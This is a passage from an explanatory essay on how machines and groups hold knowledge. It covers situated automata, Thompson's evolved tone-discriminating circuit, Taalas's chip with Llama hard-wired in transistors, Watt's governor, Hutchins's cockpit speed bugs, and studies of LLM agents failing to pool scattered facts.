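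The dispute settled an engineering question, since programmers could get much the same behaviour from either form and had practical reasons to mix them, but it produced no account of what a machine knows. Barr and Davidson admit that there was "no theory of knowledge representation" and that nobody knew why some schemes suited some tasks better than others.

Cummins thinks the dispute also obscured the difference between a rule that a system stores in memory and consults, and an instruction that it executes. The expert's rule about the plug could take either form. People called both procedural knowledge, but Cummins counts only the stored rule as something the system knows. A system that stores the rule and one that executes it may behave identically for years. The difference matters when someone wants a system to improve its own rules, because it can revise only the rules it represents.

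### What follows from a machine's state

Computer scientists meanwhile developed an exact definition of knowledge that doesn't require stored statements. In the situated-automata approach, which Rosenschein (1985) presents in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, what a machine knows depends on how its state correlates with the state of its surroundings. Rosenschein objects to the usual view that a machine knows a fact only if it has encoded the fact as a sentence or can derive it from other sentences it has encoded.

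Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) state the definition in terms of worlds and times in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*. A world is a complete possible history of the machine and its environment, and a situation is one moment in that history. A history is possible only if it is consistent with the laws of nature and the way the machine works. For any state s, let M(s) be the set of all possible situations in which the machine is in s. The machine in state s knows P if P is true in every situation in M(s).

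Cummins's fault-finder makes a small example. Let its state be the instruction it has reached, and suppose that the power test is perfectly reliable and the supply does not fail after passing it. The possible situations are then of these kinds:

| Situation | Power supply | Capacitors | Instruction reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Sound or faulty | Test the supply |
| B | Dead | Sound or faulty | Test the supply |
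| C | Works | Sound | Check the capacitors |
| D | Works | Faulty | Check the capacitors |
| E | Dead | Sound or faulty | Report a dead supply |

While the program is testing the supply, it could be in A or B, so it does not know whether the supply works. When it reaches the capacitor check, it can only be in C or D. The supply works in both, so the program knows that it works, but does not yet know whether the capacitors are sound. Now suppose the meter sometimes passes a dead supply. The program could then also be in situation F, where it has reached the capacitor check with a dead supply, so it no longer knows that the supply works. Its code and state have not changed, so whether it has the knowledge depends on what can go wrong around it.

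*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) applies the same definition to systems with several components. In one example, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If the message arrives, Bob knows the line is up, although the message isn't about the line.

Under this definition, a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. If P is true throughout M(s) and Q is true wherever P is true, then Q is true throughout M(s). Truths of arithmetic hold in every situation, so the fault-finder, and even a light switch, knows that 89 times 97 is 8,633. A machine also knows what it doesn't know. At the capacitor check, the fault-finder doesn't know whether the capacitors are sound. It is in the same state in C and D, so it lacks this knowledge in both situations and therefore knows that it lacks it.

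This would be an absurd account of what a person knows or what a machine can use. Fagin and colleagues accept the consequences because they intend the notion to be "external", a tool for designers reasoning about a system. The machine cannot use this kind of knowledge to answer questions.

Designers can make deliberate use of tacit knowledge. In one of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's examples, a machine tracks the minimum age of a man called Fred. One part of its memory holds a number and another shows whether that number is valid. If one source establishes that Fred is at least 14 and another that he is at least 18, the machine keeps the larger number. The designer gives the compiler, the program that produces the circuit, the rule that people of 18 can vote. The compiler can then build in a comparison with 18, whose output carries the information that Fred can vote. The rule is explicit for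 the designer and the compiler but tacit in the finished machine, which needs no sentence about voting and does no reasoning about it. Because the compiler did that reasoning in advance, the machine can update itself in a fixed time at every step.

The strict definition requires a perfect match between the machine's state and the world, which real sensors rarely provide. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, worked out a version that uses probabilities, but probabilities are harder to combine. If two parts of a machine each know something in the strict sense, the machine as a whole knows both things. But a fact that is very probable given the state of one part may be very improbable given the states of the others. For instance, a meter reading may make it likely that the supply works, until another sensor detects smoke.

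The definition also rules out false knowledge, since the actual situation is always one of those in M(s). Cummins's "information", by contrast, can be false, like directions that lead to the bus depot. The chess program therefore cannot know, in the state-based sense, that it should get its queen out early, because that is bad advice. In the version that considers its pieces in order, the program knows when it reaches the queen that no lesser piece had a move that scored well enough. This is true, and the error was the programmer's assumption that it would happen only late in the game.

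### Does the program think so?

Dennett himself interprets the designer's remark using what he calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing a chess computer cannot trace its circuits during the game, but can ask what a player who wanted to win would do in its position. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) explains that, on this view, if it makes sense to interpret the computer as believing that taking the queen will give it an advantage, "then that's a good theory". The belief attributed to the computer does not have to match an item inside it.

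Cummins agrees that describing systems in this way is common and useful, but he objects to doing so without asking how the description relates to what the system explicitly represents. On his account, a belief must be available as a premise and open to evidence. None of his three explanations of the early queen involves a state that meets these conditions, and he refuses to call the policy even a tacit belief.

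Predictive success can also mislead. Winograd describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed that they were very lonely, it returned a question about how long they had been very lonely. Winograd warns that "we often read into a program's behavior our own ideas" of what it understands. ELIZA only matched the words "I am" and copied whatever came next, so the input "I am therefore I think" produced "How long have you been therefore you think". Dennett can accept this example, because anyone who predicted ELIZA's replies by assuming that it understood English would soon be wrong, but his test depends on someone trying a wide enough range of predictions.

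A player who believed in bringing the queen out early would probably also expect opponents to do it, recommend it to a beginner, and perhaps give it up after enough defeats. The designer's remark correctly predicts one habit of the program, but gives no reason to expect these other behaviours. Dennett later regretted calling his view "instrumentalism" and insisted that he was a realist of a sort about beliefs. He could narrow the attribution to fit the habit, but the narrower it becomes, the less it differs from Cummins's claim that the program has a disposition to move its queen early.

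"It thinks it should get its queen out early" is a good enough explanation for an opponent, but the program's owner, who wants to fix the fault, needs to know which of Cummins's explanations is correct. If the program executes an instruction about the queen, deleting that line will fix it. If the cause is the scoring of moves, the owner can make the program less demanding in the opening, but this will also change how it plays its other pieces. If strong opponents are drawing the queen out, the owner has to improve the program's tactics for the centre. The owner can test this last diagnosis without changing the code, because if it is correct, the program should not bring its queen out early against opponents who do not give the usual replies.

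Tacit knowledge is therefore a broader category than Cummins would accept. It easily covers the executed instruction, though it is awkward to call a bad policy knowledge. It fits the centre tactics less well, because they produce early queen moves only when combined with the opponent's replies. A similar difficulty arises when several people and machines hold knowledge as a group.

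## Knowledge fixed in hardware: an evolved circuit and a hard-wired language model

If an engineer built Cummins's chess player directly in circuitry, there would be no program file to search, but the engineer's drawings would still show what each part was for. In the mid-1990s, a computer at the University of Sussex produced a circuit by trial and error on a real chip, and no such drawings exist for it. The circuit relied on physical properties of the silicon that its wiring diagram leaves out. In 2026 the Canadian company Taalas introduced a chip with a complete language model built into its transistors. The knowledge is part of the hardware in both cases, but engineers can copy the language model's weights exactly, while the Sussex circuit's settings may produce different behaviour on another chip.

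### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson describes the Sussex experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a computer can reconnect by writing new settings into the chip's memory. Each cell can apply a simple logical function to signals from its neighbours and pass the result on, or pass a signal through unchanged. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, with one input and one output. Each cell had 18 bits of settings, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

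The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone (a thousand cycles a second) from a 10 kHz tone and hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle lasts a millisecond at 1 kHz and a tenth of a millisecond at 10 kHz. The cells therefore had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than their delay, and many people thought this could not be done.

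Thompson left the design to a genetic algorithm, a procedure that improves a set of candidates by repeated random variation and selection:

1. The computer generates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string into the chip and plays ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order.
3. It measures the average output voltage during each burst. The bigger the difference between the two tones, the higher the string's score.
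4. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. It makes the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards high scores, often joining part of one parent to part of another, and flips an average of 2.7 bits in each string.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new generation.

In earlier attempts, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. These attempts failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Even the voltage measure at first rewarded useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output, so Thompson adjusted it to score them zero.

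None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms looked very strange. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

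The waveforms looked absurd because the circuit was not using its cells as logic gates. Designers of digital chips make sure that each signal settles at 0 or 1 before anything depends on it. But transistors can also produce intermediate voltages and change voltage at any moment. The algorithm had no information about how logic gates are meant to be used, and it kept whatever raised the score.

### What the circuit depended on

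To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring back from the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on a path that could reach it. He then used a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. Once the program had clamped as many cells as possible, the circuit still needed the remaining 32.

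Because the procedure tested cells one at a time, it could discard a group of cells that the circuit needed, and interventions on neural networks can fail in the same way. Clamping any one of certain cells in one corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, so the program clamped them one after another until the combined effect was noticeable. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

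Some of the 32 necessary cells had no wired path to the output. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish either. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner only added stray pulses to the output or slightly delayed its response. Clamping one other cell had a severe effect, but although that cell's own output led nowhere, two working connections ran through it. According to later work, the unconnected cells affect the circuit because they lie beside or on the routes of signals whose timing is critical, so changing the cells alters the delays. Popular retellings often present Thompson's electromagnetic suggestion as a discovery that the circuit worked by radio, and wrongly add that it failed when anyone switched off any of the unconnected cells.

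Temperature also affected the circuit. During the experiment the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, even though the algorithm had tested it only at 1 and 10 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. These temperature changes shifted the frequencies at which the output changed, and the circuit began to make mistakes, but only for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly over the whole ten-degree range in which it had evolved, although some retellings wrongly say that it worked only at the exact temperature of the laboratory.

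At 43°C the output sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. Under the state-based definition Rosenschein used, an output of 0 volts at this temperature no longer amounts to knowledge that the lower tone is playing, because it can occur with either tone. The bits in the chip's memory are the same at both temperatures.

Finally, Thompson loaded the last generation into a different ten-by-ten region of the same chip. The best circuit from the old region scored about 7 per cent lower in the new one. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the algorithm had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly.

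In this test, Thompson moved the circuit only within one chip. He asks in his paper whether it would fail on a second chip, but doesn't report trying it. The most common exaggeration, found in many retellings, is that he moved it to a second chip and it stopped working. When researchers later loaded the circuit into another chip of the same type, its performance fell. That supports the claim that the circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon, but not that it was useless anywhere else.

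### A language model in transistors

Taalas's HC1 chip holds Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024 as an ordinary file anyone could download. Computers normally keep such weights in memory chips separate from the processor. If each weight takes up two bytes, the processor must fetch 16 gigabytes to produce a single token for a single user, and it spends much of its time waiting for the data. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's co-founder and chief executive Ljubisa Bajic, describes the company's alternative, which is to store the weights in the same place as the circuits that multiply by them.

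The weights sit in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents depend on the pattern the factory prints on the chip. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Bajic as saying that one transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. Bajic would not reveal how, but did say that the design is "fully digital". To put a different model on the chip, Taalas changes only two of its metal layers. The company says it takes two months to go from receiving a model to having working cards.

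Not everything on the chip is frozen. It also has ordinary rewritable memory, which serves two purposes:

- It holds results that the attention steps computed for earlier tokens, so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. Users can adjust the context window, the amount of text that the model takes into account.
- It holds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model without altering the fixed ones.

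The usual kind of adapter is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's fixed grids of weights and x is the list of numbers going into it, the chip computes Wx. With an adapter it computes Wx + B(Ax), where A condenses the list into a few numbers and B expands them again. Several of Llama's grids have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights each. An adapter that condenses the list to 16 numbers needs only 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter by a contractor who worked on the model's fine-tuning, stresses that adapters can still change a frozen model a good deal.

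Bajic gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens a second for each user, a figure the company measured itself. But the public can try the chip through a chatbot, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens a second in the outlet's own trial. For the same model, the article lists about 230 tokens a second on Nvidia's H200 processor and 1,936 on hardware from Cerebras, the fastest of the rival suppliers it names.

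The chip trades some accuracy for this speed. Taalas rounded the weights to fit them on the chip, storing some in three bits and others in six. A three-bit weight can take eight values, a six-bit weight 64, and a weight in the original 16-bit format tens of thousands. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality, and The Kaitchup says that the rounding "clearly impacts model quality" in this first version. heise online adds that the effect on tasks harder than simple conversation is unclear. Taalas planned to use a standard four-bit format in its second generation of chips.

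In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions.

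Building the weights into transistors doesn't make the model's knowledge more explicit. If Llama's knowledge that Paris is in France is tacit when its weights are in a file, it is as tacit when they are in metal and silicon, because no single transistor has that content. The chip still computes new activations for each input, so it can form explicit representations as it runs if the same model can do so on an ordinary computer. Hard-wiring mainly makes the knowledge harder to change. An engineer can quickly alter any weight on an ordinary computer, but on the HC1 they have to counteract the weight with an adapter, put the correction in the text that the model reads, or order new chips.

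### Knowledge that cannot leave its machine

An auditor can study the model on the HC1 without opening the chip, because Llama's weights are public and anyone can run them on an ordinary computer, train probes on the activations and intervene on them. This works because the chip is digital. Its transistors vary slightly, but the design ignores small variations, so two sound chips with the same weights do the same arithmetic. However, the HC1 runs a rounded version of Llama, possibly with an adapter, and may give answers that the published model would not. An audit of the chip should therefore start from the file of rounded weights, which Taalas must have had before it could have the chip made.

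Thompson's 1,800 bits are also a file and just as easy to copy. But the bits record only which connections and functions to select, and the circuit's behaviour also depends on delays and stray electrical effects that vary from one region of silicon to the next. In this respect the bits resemble Cummins's directions to a house, which lead to the right place only if the surroundings are as the writer assumed. Researchers later simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate small chips, matching the original's logic and relative delays, but neither copy could tell the tones apart.

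In a 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method for neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton called the extreme case "mortal computation" because what the machine has learned dies with the hardware. Ordinary computing is immortal in this sense because if a computer breaks, its owner can load the same program and weights into another. Hinton pointed out that this immortality requires a great deal of energy and money. Manufacturers have to make chips behave identically, and the chips have to drive transistors hard enough to keep every 0 distinct from every 1.

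A machine that gave up this requirement could do its arithmetic using far less energy. To multiply an activation by a weight, it could apply a voltage representing the activation to a component whose conductance represents the weight. The current that flows is the product of the two, and currents that meet in one wire add together. The components would all differ slightly, and nobody would know exactly how, so each machine would have to learn settings that suited its own components, and these would be of little use to another machine.

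Learning in such hardware is difficult because the standard way of training a neural network calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. That calculation requires an accurate model of what the network does with its inputs, which is unavailable when the hardware's properties are unknown. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm partly to avoid this problem. Thompson's genetic algorithm also avoids it, since it only tries each circuit and measures the result, but it is slow. It needed about 250,000 trials to set 1,800 bits, and a language model has billions of weights.

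Hinton also described how a mortal machine could pass on its knowledge through distillation, in which a new machine learns to give the same outputs as the old one. Suppose the old machine, given a photograph, assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cat", 0.09 to "dog" and almost nothing to "lorry". The new machine trains on all of these probabilities, so it also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. The two machines end up behaving similarly with quite different settings. Distillation is more like teaching a pupil than copying a file, and it is similarly imperfect, because behaviour that the old machine would show only in situations missing from the training examples may not carry over.

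Thompson's circuit was only partly mortal. It lost 7 per cent of its score when moved to a new region, and the algorithm needed only 100 generations to adapt the population, after taking thousands to find the original solution. Most of what the algorithm had found was evidently not specific to one set of cells. Thompson also proposed making such circuits portable by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that did well on all of them could not depend on the quirks of any one chip. It might still exploit effects that all chips of that type share, so an investigator would still need the silicon, or a very good model of it, to explain how the circuit worked.

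### Does a steam governor represent speed?

Nobody has found a part of Thompson's circuit that stands for "1 kHz" the way a line in a file stands for a tax rate. Some philosophers think that intelligent behaviour may not need such parts. Tim van Gelder argued this in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the example of the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century.

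A steam engine driving machinery in a mill has to run at a steady speed even when the steam pressure changes or workers connect more machines. Van Gelder first imagines a computer controlling the speed. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve, adjust the valve and repeat. Each step would produce or use a number that represents something, such as the engine's speed or the valve's setting.

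Watt's governor controls a steam engine's speed without any such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from it. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the rising arms let in less steam and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens.

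The motion of the arms follows an equation. Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, and n the gear ratio between engine and spindle, so that the spindle turns at nω. With g for gravity, l for the length of the arms and r for friction at the hinges,

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ′ is the rate at which the angle is changing and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ is changing. The first term on the right comes from the spin, which throws the arms outwards. Gravity pulls them back down, and friction slows them. If the engine runs steadily for long enough, the arms stop rising or falling, so θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns once a second, and at about 66 degrees when it turns 1.1 times a second.

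Van Gelder thinks it is a mistake to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The angle corresponds neatly to the speed only when both are steady. While the speed is changing, which is when the governor has to correct it, the arms lag behind, and the same angle can occur at different speeds. The angle and the speed also affect each other all the time, so there is no moment at which one part delivers a measurement and another part acts on it. More generally, he argues that the equation for the arms, together with one for the engine, explains everything the governor does without any reference to representation.

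William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. On his account, a representation stands in for something else, and a system uses it to deal with that thing. The steam valve cannot respond directly to the speed of a wheel, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a position that a linkage can pass on to the valve. The arms carry information about the speed, and the valve uses that information to control the speed. Bechtel does not see the lag as a problem, because a representation can be inaccurate. A thermometer that takes a minute to respond still represents the temperature, though inaccurately for most of that minute.

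Bechtel's argument about the lag is stronger than van Gelder's. Van Gelder's point about explanation is harder to answer, because the equations predict the motion without mentioning representation. But they don't explain why the arms are there. A mechanic whose engine is running too fast wants to know which part is supposed to track the speed, and can test the answer by lifting the arms by hand to see whether the valve closes.

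The angle is still not an explicit representation as defined for the shop tills, because the governor can use it only to move the valve, not as a premise. No moving part of the governor stands for the desired engine speed. That speed depends on the length of the linkage and the weight and gearing of the parts, so the governor's knowledge of it is tacit, even though a mechanic can change the speed by adjusting the linkage.

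Bechtel's account also applies to Thompson's circuit. Each cycle of a tone consists of a high pulse followed by a gap, and the pulse lasts ten times longer for the lower tone. Researchers later found that the circuit's logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and they could then detect no activity until the pulse ended. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output took the correct value for the pulse's length. Something in the chip must therefore have kept a trace of that length, which the rest of the circuit used to set the output. By Bechtel's standard the trace represents the pulse's length, although nobody could read it or locate it. The researchers guessed that a small electrical charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

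## Knowledge spread over several parts: an airliner cockpit and teams of AI agents

When an airliner slows down to land, its crew must change the shape of the wings at the right speeds. A weight display, a printed booklet, movable markers on a dial and two pilots each supply part of what the crew needs to do this. Knowledge is dispersed when, as here, many parts each hold some of it and none holds all of it. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits, argues in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that much of this memory lies outside the pilots' heads.

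### One descent

Wings designed for fast flight do not produce enough lift at landing speeds. Pilots therefore extend panels called slats, usually on the front edge of the wing, and flaps, usually on the rear edge. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew need a new set of speeds for every landing. They can't extend all the panels early to be safe, because fast air puts heavy loads on them.

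Hutchins describes the procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies, while the other, whom airlines call the "pilot not flying", handles the radio, checklists and aircraft systems.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the instrument panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds.
2. The pilot not flying opens a booklet of speed cards at the page for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. The page gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats extended and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.
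3. The pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud and the pilot flying repeats them. Each slides four markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the edge of his or her own airspeed dial.
4. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft slows. When the needle nears the bug at 227 knots, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves a lever to the label that matches the call. They extend the flaps in the same way as the speed falls further.
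5. On the final approach, the pilots check their bugs against each other's and against the card. Another marker inside the dial, the orange "salmon bug", now shows the target speed. At 500 feet above the airfield, the pilot not flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute.

| Stage | Where the speeds are | What an observer in the cockpit can read |
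|---|---|---|
| Before the descent | In the booklet, with a page for each weight | Every set of speeds, but not which set will apply |
| After the pilot picks a card | On the open page | The speeds and the weight they belong to |
| While the pilots set the bugs | In spoken words and the pilots' short-term memory | The words, but only as the pilots say them |
| Until the aircraft slows | In the positions of the bugs on two dials, and still on the card | The positions, but not the wing setting that goes with each |
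| While the wings change shape | In the bugs, the spoken call and the lever's position | All of these |
| Final approach | In the salmon bug and the callouts | The bug and the words |

An outsider can read far more of this memory than of a pilot's brain, which is one reason Hutchins chose to study the cockpit. The pilots probably remember some of the speeds too, but nobody can observe how many or for how long.

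The knowledge of how to match the wings to the speed on this particular flight is dispersed across the weight display, the booklet, the bugs and the pilots. The display shows the aircraft's weight but no speeds. The booklet lists speeds for every weight but does not show what this aircraft weighs. The bugs mark the right speeds, but nothing printed on the dial links them to wing settings. The pilots know those links, and once they have set the bugs, they do not need to remember any speeds. The landing speed itself, 128, is not dispersed, because once the card is open it is represented explicitly in several places.

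### Do only the pilots know?

In Hutchins's account, the bugs replace a task that needs memory with one that needs eyesight. Without them, the pilot would have to remember each speed, read the needle's value from the scale and compare the two numbers. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a mark. The pilot's memory has not improved, so Hutchins rejects the objection that only the pilots know anything here and that the card and the bugs merely help them remember. He thinks that calling the bugs a memory aid credits one person with something that the whole arrangement does.

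In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that knowledge can exist outside the head. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

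Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that this takes "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also describe a twin who is physically identical to Otto but has written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and nothing inside his body accounts for the difference.

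Clark and Chalmers count only some notebooks as part of a person's mind. Otto's qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it and automatically trusts what he reads there. They are less confident about a further condition, that he consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates their claim that an outside device can be part of a person's thinking from their claim that a particular belief can lie outside the brain, and considers the second more contentious.

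The cockpit fits Otto's case imperfectly. Crews do not trust the bugs automatically, because procedure requires them to check the settings against the card and the other dial. The bugs also serve two people, so it is unclear whose belief they would be part of. But Hutchins does not need the claim about personal beliefs, because he attributes the memory to the cockpit. The evidence is causal. If someone slid the bug at 227 knots down to 207, the pilot flying would probably call for the slats too late unless a check caught the error. Otto's twin illustrates the same kind of intervention on a notebook. The objection is right that the bugs would guide nothing without pilots who knew what they meant, but it does not follow that the pilots hold the speeds in memory.

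### What a group knows together

In epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from what its members know, taken together. This definition extends the state-based one that Rosenschein used for single machines. The group has distributed knowledge of P if P is true in every situation that is compatible with every member's state.

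*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two AI agents, language models that carry out tasks and can message each other. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. Suppose the two types, A and B, are equally likely and the delivery does not depend on the order. The customer ordered A and received B.

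| Ordered | Delivered | Do they match? | Possible for the agent that saw the order? | Possible for the agent that saw the delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | Yes | No |
| A | B | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | A | No | No | No |
| B | B | Yes | No | Yes |

Each agent is left with two possible situations, one where the connectors match and one where they don't, so neither knows whether the delivery was right. The connectors don't match in the only situation that is possible for both agents, so the pair has distributed knowledge that the delivery was wrong.

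If the agents tell each other the connector types, both will know whether the connectors match. They will learn nothing from exchanging only their estimates of the chance of a match, because each would give 50 per cent whatever connector it had seen. Chu and Shen tested language models on 60 orders that also specified properties such as capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 orders, while giving the specifications to one model produced the right answer for all 60.

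The logical definition is broader than dispersed knowledge in one respect, because a group has distributed knowledge of anything that even one member knows. It also does not require anyone to put the pieces together. Two strangers can have distributed knowledge of a fact that neither will ever learn. In the cockpit, the card, the bugs and the callouts bring the pieces together on every flight.

### Scattered knowledge and tacit knowledge

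An economy is a much larger example of a system whose knowledge no one holds alone. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well by calculation. Economists had worked out the mathematical conditions for the best use of resources, but those conditions assume data that nobody has in full. A shipper makes a living by knowing which ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of opportunities that may be gone in a week. This knowledge is local and soon out of date. It is also lost in statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter to a buyer.

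Hayek thought that prices solve much of the problem. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world start using less. Hardly any of them need to know what happened to the source, because the higher price leads them to act as if they knew.

Hayek claimed that some knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics. This is weaker than saying that people cannot put the knowledge into words, a claim he came closer to making in later essays on rules that people follow but cannot state. A shipping agent can telephone a merchant about an empty hold. The same agent may also have a feel for which captains will wait an hour for late cargo, but be unable to explain it. Telephone calls can pool the facts about empty holds, but the feel for captains is both scattered and tacit, so a merchant has to employ the agent to benefit from it.

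One can distinguish the two by writing down everything each member can state and giving it all to one competent reader. If the reader reaches the conclusion, the knowledge was merely scattered. The two connector types pass this test, but the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out fails it when the habit results from weak tactics for the centre combined with strong opponents' replies. Neither side's statements would mention the queen, so someone has to work out or watch how the two sides play together.

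The cockpit has examples of both kinds. The weight and the speeds are merely scattered. But the pilot not flying must also report any departure of more than five knots from the target speed, and the easiest way to judge this is to use the shape of the salmon bug. Its base is about ten knots wide, so the speed is close enough if the needle points at any part of it. A Boeing engineer told Hutchins that the specification for the 757 and 767 dial did not state the width of the base. On the drawings, the base just fits between two large marks on the scale, so that the bug is easy to find and never hides more than one mark. The five-knot limit is therefore built into the bug, although nobody put it there for that purpose, and the check also depends on pilots' habit of using the bug this way.

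### Teams that do not pool their facts

A group may fail to use knowledge scattered among its members even when they could pool it by talking. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of people a task now known as a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that different members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents.

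In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
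- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open.

The agents vote, discuss the problem for several rounds and vote again. Nobody tells them that their information differs. Across 15 models, an average of 30.1 per cent of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent of single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 points below its score with all the facts. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent before any discussion.

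To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason against the leading option, for two rounds; then each weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
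| Each agent states everything it has in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

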